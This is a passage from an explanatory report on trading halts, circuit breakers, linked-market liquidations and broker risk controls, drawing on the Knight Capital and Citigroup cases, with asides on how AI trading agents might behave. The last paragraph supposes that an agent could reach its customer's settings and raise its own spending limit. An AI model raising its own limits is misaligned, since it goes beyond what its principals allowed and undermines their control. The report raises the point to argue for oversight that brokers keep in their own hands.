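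*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gave the first well-known model of this kind. Some investors in the model have to trade for outside reasons, such as needing cash, but can choose when. The prospect of a halt makes them trade earlier than they otherwise would, when fewer people are ready to take the other side, so prices move more. The paper also considers a large market and a small one that halt together. Traders move from the large market to the small one, which makes prices steadier in the large market and more erratic in the small one.

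One could object that Subrahmanyam's model simply assumes a need to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) obtains a magnet effect without that assumption. In its model, everyone has the same information and trading costs nothing. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast a dividend will grow, and the optimists borrow to hold more shares. If the price falls a set percentage below its starting level, the share market closes for the rest of the day.

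While the market is open, the price is an average of the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, weighted by their wealth. An optimist with a loan could lose everything if bad news came during a closure, because he could not sell his shares, so he has to repay the whole loan before trading stops. The pessimists must then be willing to hold their portion of the stock, so the price drops abruptly to their valuation, however little of the wealth they own.

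Suppose the optimists have 90% of the wealth and value a share at $100, while the pessimists value it at $90. The price is about $99 while the market is open and falls to $90 when it closes. If the two groups are equally rich, it falls only from $95 to $90. This is why Chen and his co-authors find that a circuit breaker adds most to volatility when the pessimists have little money.

The optimists expect this, so they start to sell before the price reaches the threshold, and their selling brings the closure nearer. The effect is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches it. In the model, a tight threshold does make very large daily price ranges less likely. But a regulator who picks a threshold by counting past falls of that size will underestimate how often it will halt the market, because traders in the past had no halt to sell ahead of. By this reasoning, even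 BOFIT's count of 20 halts in one summer would have been too low.

The model fits China's 7% threshold better than the American one, because an investor with a loan can usually wait out a 15-minute halt. It also requires a lot of borrowing, since otherwise the optimists would have no loans to repay.

### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the model, adds a test on American data. The economists used records of E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, further sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises, and trading volume went up. The model predicts changes in these directions, but Vereckey's summary for the economists' business school, *The dark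 side of stock market circuit breakers*, does not give their size.

A market close to a 7% threshold has already fallen a long way, and markets that have just fallen a long way are volatile with or without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of the volatility the breaker causes. The ideal test would compare equally large falls with and without a possible halt. The 3:25 p.m. cut-off allows this comparison in principle, because a 7% fall after that time does not trigger a halt, but falls that large are too rare for the comparison to be of much use.

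The MWCB Working Group studied the same market and found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07%, then rebounded before reaching the 7% threshold. On the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed, which the group took as a sign that prices were moving toward a level set by the market rather than being drawn to the threshold.

This argument is weaker than the group suggests, because early selling may have triggered a halt sooner even if the price kept falling afterwards. The group's best evidence is from 16 March, when the index came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold but did not cross it. That is only one day, and the group's members have a stake in the halts because they run them or trade under them.

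Studies of daily price limits, which stop a single share from trading beyond a set price that day, have many more cases to work with, but they disagree. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) tracked trade sizes, returns, volatility, bid-ask gaps and waiting orders within the day, and found that trading calmed down as shares approached their limits, more so at the lower limit than at the upper one. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) claims the opposite, because the largest volume of sell orders in a share grew with the time for which the share had been illiquid. This shows that sellers were queueing in shares that buyers had already deserted, but it doesn't show that prices sped up as they approached a limit.

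The finding of calmer trading is also weak evidence against a magnet effect in market-wide halts, because a share at its daily limit can still trade at that price, and an investor who cannot sell it can usually sell something else. Neither is possible when the whole market closes.

Other researchers have studied what happens after trading resumes, with mixed findings. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines the four American halts using a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group over the same period. It reports that volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased immediately after reopening, but trading volume also increased, with buyers particularly drawn to the shares that had fallen most. The MWCB Working Group examined the rest of each day and found that quotes soon became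 steadier.

Both results can be true, because trading is busy just after a reopening, while people are still working out what things are worth. Neither result shows whether prices would have settled as quickly without a halt. Hui Chen, the lead author of the model, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold that month, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

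Very short pauses have drawn more criticism. Hautsch and Horvath found in 2019 that trading interruptions raised volatility and moved prices in undesirable ways, according to Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*. Winkelmann and Yao think that studies of this type have a common flaw, because they assume that the true value of the shares stayed constant or that changes in it cancelled out. Their own study therefore uses moments when the value changed for a known reason, the release of American inflation figures between 2020 and 2025. Some of these releases set off five-second pauses in E-mini futures, much like the one of 6 May 2010. (In mid-2024, a move of more than 1.5 index points within a millisecond was enough.)

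For each release, they estimated how far the news should have moved the price, then compared that with how far the price had moved once it settled. After ordinary releases, the two seldom differed by more than chance would explain. After releases that set off a pause, the two differed much more often, mostly because the price had moved too far. This is some of the better evidence that a pause can distort prices, but it is not conclusive, because the biggest surprises set off the pauses, and an estimate based on ordinary news is most likely to be wrong for those surprises.

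Research on the Chinese halts can draw on only two days of data. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues added a little evidence by studying spillovers between China's two classes of shares, A and B, and judged the halts unfavourably. I don't think the magnet effect has been proven anywhere, but the Chinese closures are the most plausible case of it, and there is good theoretical reason to expect a weaker effect before a 15-minute halt.

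### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to set the thresholds further from ordinary price movements and from each other. Chen advises regulators to set them in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which would have meant wider thresholds in China than in the United States. However, a wide threshold may not trigger when it should, as in May 2010. An advisory subcommittee to the SEC still proposed in 2016 to raise the first threshold from 7% back to 10%, citing China as part of its evidence. The MWCB Working Group rejected the idea after March 2020.

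Another approach is to base the halt on something other than the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which a halt triggered by volatility reduces the magnet effect. Such a rule would probably miss a steady slide, and traders can calculate volatility as well as an exchange can. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, liken early selling to a bank run and propose that the rule also consider what is likely to happen next. Chen would have regulators look for direct signs that trading has broken down. Both proposals require more judgement than a fixed percentage does, and judgement takes longer than the one second available on 16 March 2020.

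Making halts less predictable also has a drawback, because traders value knowing how a halt will unfold. After the first American halt, several members of an industry task force doubted that it made sense to stop trading so soon after the opening. By the fourth they had changed their minds, because firms had learned what to expect. Shares reopened fastest after that fourth halt, on 18 March, which may reflect this learning, although the fall that day was also more gradual. The CSRC had made a similar argument when it asked for time on 5 January 2016, but its thresholds were so tight that the market reached them again two days later.

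### Whether AI agents would join the rush

The idea that AI agents would create a magnet effect by selling ahead of a halt is so far conjecture. Simulations have mostly been used to study other questions. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used artificial traders that follow fixed rules, and states that it left out traders who hurry to sell near a threshold. Wang and Saxena tested traders built on language models in a market with halts, but their reported results cover whether the halts prevented crashes and how much ordinary trading was lost. Their agents running on Google's Gemini bought when prices dipped, which would work against a magnet effect, but agents with another model or other instructions might do the reverse.

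There are reasons to expect a rush. The thresholds are public, and an agent that has to raise cash by the end of the day can compare *c* with *p* × *L* as easily as a fund manager can. Agents that share a model could also reach the same answer at about the same time, whereas human traders panic at more varied times.

Other features of today's agents, however, could make them less likely to rush to trade before a halt. Robinhood's agents can use only the money in their own accounts, so they have no loans to repay before a closure, and the mechanism in Chen's model would not apply to them. The mechanism in Subrahmanyam's model still could, if their principals need cash. An agent that checks prices every ten minutes would also probably have missed the two minutes of trading between the halts on 7 January 2016.

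*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026), which deals with bets on events made partly with borrowed money, argues that a halt at a known point can concentrate trading just before it and make advance knowledge of the halt more valuable. The paper does not measure these effects. If the paper is right, a platform that runs its own market for agents could see fewer forced sales after introducing a halt and wrongly conclude that the risk of manipulation has fallen.

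A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups of simulated agents the same holdings and bad news, tell only one group that trading will close for the day if the price falls 7%, and compare how fast each group sells once the price has fallen 5%.

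## Halts and forced sales across linked markets: 24 August 2015 and 10 October 2025

A trading pause can work as designed in one product and still do harm in another, because many traders use the price of one product to price another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, trading in American exchange-traded funds paused more than a thousand times, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned. On 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges had no common halt, and their own safeguards forcibly closed traders' positions.

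On 24 August 2015, SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below its previous close, according to a December 2015 research note by SEC staff, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. and back above its opening price by 9:40. In a 2016 report for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues counted 1,278 trading pauses that day, against 39 on a typical day. Of these, 1,061 were in exchange-traded funds and similar products and 217 in ordinary shares. The SEC counted 1,058 and 220 respectively, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80% of the funds and similar products did not pause.

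### Why fund prices fell below the value of their holdings

An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, but its own shares trade at whatever price buyers and sellers agree on. Market makers keep that price close to the value of the basket because they profit from doing so. If the basket is worth $100 and the fund trades at $99, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the basket and keep most of the difference. The buying pushes the fund's price back towards $100.

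To do this, a market maker needs current prices for the basket and a way to sell it. Both were in short supply on 24 August. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange that lists most of the funds, opened everything at 9:30. At the NYSE, human dealers helped open each share, and they delayed opening many that had far more sellers than buyers. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Other venues were already trading those shares, but market makers had lost their usual source of prices. Pauses in individual shares then left them with even fewer current prices.

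Suppose 60% of a $100 basket of shares is trading, down 6%, and the other 40% has not opened. If a market maker expects the missing shares to open between 5% and 15% down, the basket is worth between $90.40 and $94.40. A cautious market maker will bid less than $90.40, even if the true value turns out to be $94.

Selling the basket was also difficult. Stock index futures, the usual substitute, had fallen to their own price limits. Restrictions on selling borrowed shares (short selling) took effect in more than 2,000 securities. As in May 2010, some market makers had reached their internal risk limits, and some firms' programs had probably misclassified the strange prices as data errors. Market makers also told the NYSE they had feared that a market-wide halt would leave them holding shares they could not sell, or that exchanges would later cancel one of two offsetting trades.

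Meanwhile, small investors were selling, often through stop-loss orders. In the first half hour, market orders on NYSE Arca accounted for 7.7 times as many fund shares as in July, while the number of shares bid for and offered near the current price was more than 90% below normal. At their lowest points, 320 funds and similar products were more than 20% below the previous close. Some of them hold foreign shares or use borrowed money, so some of these falls were in line with their holdings. But the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

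### How much the missing prices explain

Late openings cannot fully explain the discounts. The QQQ fund holds only Nasdaq shares, all of which opened at 9:30, yet it traded at a large discount until 9:37. Wilson and colleagues had reason to stress this, since critics were blaming the NYSE's slow openings. But SEC staff made the same point, as Nadig (2015) noted in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*.

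In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that the quarter of funds with the largest jump in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The ratio was five for loss of liquidity and 21 for how closely a fund usually followed the S&P 500. The last ratio may be so high because investors in a hurry to leave the American market sell broad funds first. A model with four such measures perfectly separated 20 similar funds into those that paused and those that did not, though a perfect result means less with so few funds.

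*Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (SEC, 2017), which Cornerstone Research prepared for the SEC, compares three funds that track the S&P 500. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the futures price, but trading in the third fund, IVV, paused twice and its price moved far from the futures price. Between the two pauses, the gap between IVV's bids and offers widened to more than 250 times its average, compared with about six times for the other two funds. Missing share prices cannot explain the difference, because the three funds hold nearly the same shares. The first pause may have driven market makers out of IVV, or they may have left before it. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory and did not test which came first.

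### Why the same funds kept pausing

Cornerstone studied 462 funds on which investors could also trade options. Trading paused in 90 of them, including 50 that paused more than four times and one that paused 11 times. (The SEC's covering memo gives 90 as the number that did not pause, but Cornerstone's breakdown adds up to 90 that did.) When a fund paused, trading in its options also stopped, and dealers were slow to post firm quotes for these options even when trading was allowed.

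Many of the repeated halts came from NYSE Arca's reopening rules. For a fund priced above $50, the reopening auction could not set a price more than 1% away from the last sale. The limit was 2% for funds between $25 and $50, and 5% for those below $25. At 9:45 the price bands also narrowed to half their opening width.

Suppose a fund with holdings worth $58 falls to its lower band of $48.00 before 9:45 and pauses. By the time it reopens, buyers are willing to pay $58, but the auction cannot go above $48.96. The upper band is now 5% above that price, so the fund rises to $51.41 and pauses again. It pauses twice more, at $54.52 and $57.82, before an auction can reach $58. The fund fell in one move, but it needs three more pauses, totaling at least 15 minutes, to recover.

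More than 60% of the day's pauses came as prices were rising. One market maker described the pattern to the NYSE as "'elevator down' at the open and 'stairs up' at 9:45". The pauses were supposed to protect investors from bad prices, but these ones kept bad prices in place for longer.

### A market-wide halt that did not trigger

The slow openings also interfered with the market-wide halt. The official S&P 500 index used prices from each company's listing exchange, so any NYSE share that had not yet opened still counted at the previous Friday's close. The official index never fell more than 5.2%. The value of SPY's holdings, calculated from live trades on all venues, was down 8% at its lowest, which would have been enough to trigger the 7% halt.

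It is hard to know whether a fifteen-minute halt would have helped on 24 August 2015. It would have given the NYSE time to open trading in most of its shares, and fewer people would have sold funds at absurd prices. But SPY had recovered to its opening price by 9:40, and a halt would have delayed that recovery.

### What the exchanges changed

In the Federal Register notice *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), NYSE Arca conceded that its reopening limits had been "too narrow" and asked to widen them temporarily to 3%, 5% and 10%.

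The exchanges then agreed on a common procedure, which NYSE Arca set out in a second filing under the same title in the Federal Register (2016). If a security's price was falling before the pause, the auction may now reopen it at any price up to the upper band that applied before the pause. In the example above, that band was $58.66, so the fund could return to $58 in one step. The auction may also reopen the fund at up to 5% below the lower band, or $45.60. Each five-minute extension for lack of buyers lowers that limit by another $2.40.

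The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) requires other venues to wait for this auction before they resume trading. Previously, they could resume after ten minutes whether or not the listing exchange was ready, and they still can if a technical fault prevents that exchange from reopening. The order also forbids venues to resume without price bands. On 24 August 2015, trading had sometimes resumed a few milliseconds before the bands arrived, which allowed 4,059 trades outside them.

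These changes deal with the repeated pauses, but they can also keep a security paused for longer. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that longer pauses in shares could cause funds to be mispriced more often and for longer.

The rules coordinate halts in a single security across all the venues that trade it, but they don't coordinate halts in a fund with halts in the shares it owns. The NYSE report advised against pausing a fund whenever enough of its holdings had paused. Funds of Japanese shares, for instance, trade normally in New York while Tokyo is closed, and a fund's price is sometimes the best available estimate of what its holdings are worth. The report was more favorable to a market-wide halt triggered by the number of paused securities, which would not have depended on a stale index.

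### Crypto's forced sales on 10 October 2025

The crypto crash began after President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from that day's high, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and a smaller token, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance.

Many of the positions were in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date whose holders put up only part of the position's value as collateral. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to hold contracts on 100 tokens at $100 each. A fall to $90 would use up all of the collateral, so the exchange's software sells the position shortly before the price falls that far, which is called automatic liquidation. A forced sale can push the price down enough to trigger another, as happened with stop-loss orders in May 2010.

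If the price drops straight to $85, the sale leaves a loss of $500 that the trader's collateral does not cover. An insurance fund normally pays for this. If the fund cannot, the exchange may use auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions to cover other traders' losses. Say another trader had bet on a fall when the price was $100. The exchange closes her position against the failed one at $90 instead of $85. She makes $1,000 rather than $1,500, and the $500 difference covers the loss. The exchange stays solvent without having to find a buyer in an empty market.

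*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports of widespread auto-deleveraging on 10 October 2025, including on Binance and the blockchain-based exchange Hyperliquid. Auto-deleveraging is standard practice. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) quotes an estimate that 95% of perpetual futures trading takes place on exchanges that use a queue to decide whose positions to close.

The usual figure for 10 October 2025 is more than $19 billion of positions liquidated within 24 hours, as Loke reports in *What Is October 10th?* That is the size of the positions; the money lost would be about a tenth as much if traders had put up 10%. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts only $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it in 40 minutes. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, from the newsletter insights4vc, puts Hyperliquid alone above $10 billion, so the counts don't cover the same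 things. It also reports that Binance used about $188 million of its insurance fund to cover bad debts.

### How one exchange's safeguard affects another

Suppose the trader who had bet on a fall was a market maker who had bought 100 tokens on a second exchange and used the bet to offset the risk of holding them. After the first exchange closes her bet, she still owns 100 tokens in a falling market, and her safest course is to sell them. Closing the bet protects the first exchange but moves the selling to the second. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that losing one side of a hedge can lead to the liquidation of the rest of a portfolio.

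Shared collateral also links markets, because many exchanges let traders back all their positions with one pool of assets. A fall in one asset can then force sales of the others. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to $0.67 on Binance but stayed within 0.3% of a dollar on two blockchain exchanges, according to Seward & Kissel. If an exchange values collateral at its own price, 10,000 USDe would count as $6,700 at that low, although the owner could sell it elsewhere for almost $10,000.

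Traders could have narrowed such gaps by moving money between exchanges, but some exchanges' interfaces froze, which prevented some traders from doing so, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*. For those traders, the freeze was in effect an unplanned trading halt, but it did not stop forced sales.

The tariff announcement, the forced sales and the use of auto-deleveraging are well established, but it is unclear how much each exchange added to the fall. Loke reports that Star Xu, chief executive of the exchange OKX, blamed Binance's "irresponsible marketing campaigns" for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe. Xu runs a competitor, and if insights4vc is right that Hyperliquid closed more positions than any other venue, trouble at Binance is unlikely to fully explain what happened. There is also no good estimate of how much selling came from traders who had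 lost their hedges.

### Two agent platforms and one pause

The same thing could happen on a small scale between platforms for AI agents. Suppose platforms A and B both sell computing time at about $2.00 an hour. In a normal 15 minutes, buyers' agents buy 600 hours on A and 300 on B. B has 300 hours on offer at $2.00, 200 at $2.20, 200 at $2.60 and 100 at $4.00.

A faulty agent drives up the price on A, and A pauses trading for 15 minutes. Half of A's buyers can wait. The others need 300 hours now, so their agents go to B, where demand doubles to 600 hours. The last of these hours sells for $2.60, 30% above the usual price.

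Suppose that the 200 hours at $2.20 came from an agent that buys on A and resells on B. While A is paused, this agent cannot restock and does not know what an hour is worth, so it withdraws its offer. The last buyers on B then face a price of $4.00, double the usual one. If B has a circuit breaker set at 50%, B pauses too, although nothing was wrong on B itself.

The result depends on which traders move to B. If A's sellers also offered 300 hours on B at $2.00, the price there would hardly change. If the buyers' principals had set a limit of $2.50 an hour, their agents would have waited. If nobody on B bought from A or looked at its prices, the only effect would be the extra buyers.

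A joint pause would prevent the jump on B, but it would hold up every buyer on both platforms because of a fault on one. A less disruptive step would be for A to keep publishing the orders it collects during the pause, as stock exchanges do before a reopening auction. The reselling agent would still have some idea of the price, though it could not restock until A reopened.

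## Knight Capital, Citigroup and limits checked before an order is sent

In the example of platforms A and B, A paused only after a faulty agent had driven up the price there. A check on the agent's orders before they reached A might have prevented both the price jump and the pause. American and European rules require brokers to make such checks on the share orders they send to exchanges. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and a trader at Citigroup mistakenly ordered the sale of $444 billion of shares in 2022. Both firms had many checks, but the checks had gaps between them.

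### The eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

A Knight router called SMARS split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges. The router had an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code, so Power Peg could no longer stop when a parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

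In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once turned that function on. From 27 July technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Setting the flag to "yes" therefore turned on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

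At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, Power Peg sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The router kept trading while technology staff searched for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse because Power Peg then handled the orders on those servers too.

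Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades, but Knight still lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

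In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The single-stock circuit breakers of the time reacted only to sudden moves, so they were a poor defence against a fault that spread trades over 154 stocks and 45 minutes.

### The rule that was already in force

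The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure almost two years earlier, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar private venue. All of its requirements were in force by the end of November 2011.

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to set credit thresholds for its customers and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed these thresholds. They must also reject erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates and orders outside set limits on price or size, which can apply to each order or to all orders sent over a short period. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive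 must certify that they comply with the rule.

Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit threshold of $5 million. The customer has bought $3 million of shares and has orders for another $1.5 million waiting at an exchange. A new order for $600,000 would bring the total to $5.1 million, so the broker's software rejects it. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says the rejection must happen before the order reaches the exchange, so a broker may not send the order and then try to cancel it. The broker sets the threshold using its business judgement, but must be able to justify its choice. It may raise a threshold that has started to block orders if it records why.

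### Where Knight's checks were

Most of Knight's checks on faulty orders came before the router. The 212 parent orders had nothing wrong with them, so they passed. The router then created the faulty orders, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges. The SEC suggested a simple check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

Knight capped limit prices at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but the cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including these 212 orders.

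The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. If they had accumulated at an even pace, they would have passed that limit within a second. But the limit was not connected to the systems that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop them. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk showed positions only after the trades, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, so staff had to remember each limit. Senior staff saw the large positions soon after the opening, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account also held shares from other sources.

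Blocking all orders whenever this one account passed $2 million might have disrupted ordinary business. But at that pace, even a firm-wide threshold of $100 million would have stopped the orders in less than a minute if it had been connected to the router. Knight knew how to build such a control, since it already had one that automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they lost too much.

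The SEC also said that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. That is true, but a check on orders leaving the router would also have caught faults that nobody had foreseen. Knight had a similar warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

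Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of its trading loss, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Citigroup's error began with a trader's typing mistake, and its systems flagged the order before it went out. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at the bank's London broker wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

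The trader checked the size of the order in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. But the price feed was down, so the system used a price of -1. The field displayed -58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 came from hard limits and the rest from soft limits, which a trader can override. The order had also triggered a $100 million soft limit on the whole basket, but because the price feed was down, that warning showed only that the basket's value could not be found.

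The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. A final box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The FCA gives these figures for what happened to the basket.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
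| Rejected by the trading program | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The total was limited partly because the trading program was spreading the orders over the rest of the day. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

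The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. Together they exceeded the trading loss, unlike Knight's penalty. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them. Testing the whole path of an order might also have exposed the fault at Knight.

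### What hard and soft limits can each catch

Citigroup's hard limits worked, but they were in the wrong place or set too high. The main limit blocked any order for more than $2 billion in a single stock. The average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed even though the basket was more than 7,000 times its intended size. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of the basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, but the bank had never introduced it in London.

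Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far. Citigroup had loosened it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and did not review it until after the error. The control suspended only eight of the orders. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup restored the 5% setting, cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million and added the missing limit on whole baskets.

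A hard limit must leave room for the largest order the firm might want to send, so it can stop only very large errors. The $4 billion limit is about 69 times what the London trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed an extra zero and entered $580 million, the basket would have passed. For errors of that size, a firm has to rely on soft limits and on someone reading the warnings.

One clear warning might not have worked any better than the 711 that failed. The final box gave the total of $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK anyway, having already dismissed hundreds of warnings and seen what looked like the right figure on the order screen. A warning shown to the person who made the mistake may not be much of a check, however well a firm designs it.

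The European Union's rules for automated trading are stricter about overrides. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, a firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only if risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it, and the exception may cover only that trade. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, treats hard limits as mandatory and soft limits as strongly recommended, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. An AI agent could dismiss a soft warning at least as quickly as the trader did, so brokers that offer soft limits for agents would need to send the warnings to someone else.

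### What a kill switch stops, and what it leaves behind

RTS 6 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all of its orders or any group of them.

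Several parties can make that decision. Each firm writes its own policy on when to use the switch, and its compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able at any time to reach someone who does. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must be able to stop their orders. Exchanges have their own switch, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lets them use after they or a regulator have suspended a member.

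Taken literally, RTS 6's kill functionality only cancels waiting orders, which a program that is still running could replace at once. Knight's router was constantly sending new orders, so cancelling the waiting ones would have achieved little unless Knight also disconnected the router. RTS 6 covers this with a separate requirement that firms be able to shut down a trading program.

Neither step undoes trades. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes, and its positions had built up evenly until then, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions. It would then have had to close them quickly and move prices against itself, or close them slowly and risk losses if the market moved. Citigroup's trader cancelled the orders after about 14 minutes, but by then the bank had sold roughly $1.34 billion more than it intended. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan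 how they will manage the remaining positions and orders, and to be able to shut down without causing disorder in the market.

Both firms lost the most time working out what was wrong. At Citigroup, the team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders, but was calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed the error first, from a risk display, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders. Another team's software filtered out nearly all of the suspension alerts, and that team sent its first e-mail about 20 minutes after the cancellation.

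An automatic switch avoids this delay. RTS 6 requires one that counts how often a trading strategy has been carried out and disables the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's router made an average of about 19,000 trades for each parent order, so a counter would probably have stopped it early, though that depends on what Knight had chosen to count. A similar counter would suit AI agents, which can also get stuck repeating an action.

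### Which of these duties cover an AI agent's order

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 mentions AI agents, but both can apply to their orders. The SEC's staff wrote in 2014 that Rule 15c3-5 covers all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them from pre-programmed instructions. An AI agent fits neither description exactly, but the word "all" makes an exception unlikely. An agent's order to buy shares on an American exchange must therefore pass the checks of the broker that gives it access.

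The requirement of direct and exclusive control is especially useful with agents. Robinhood's customers can set limits on what their agents trade, but these could not replace the broker's thresholds, which under the rule only the broker can adjust. An agent that gained access to its customer's settings might raise its own spending limit, but it could not use them to raise the broker's threshold.

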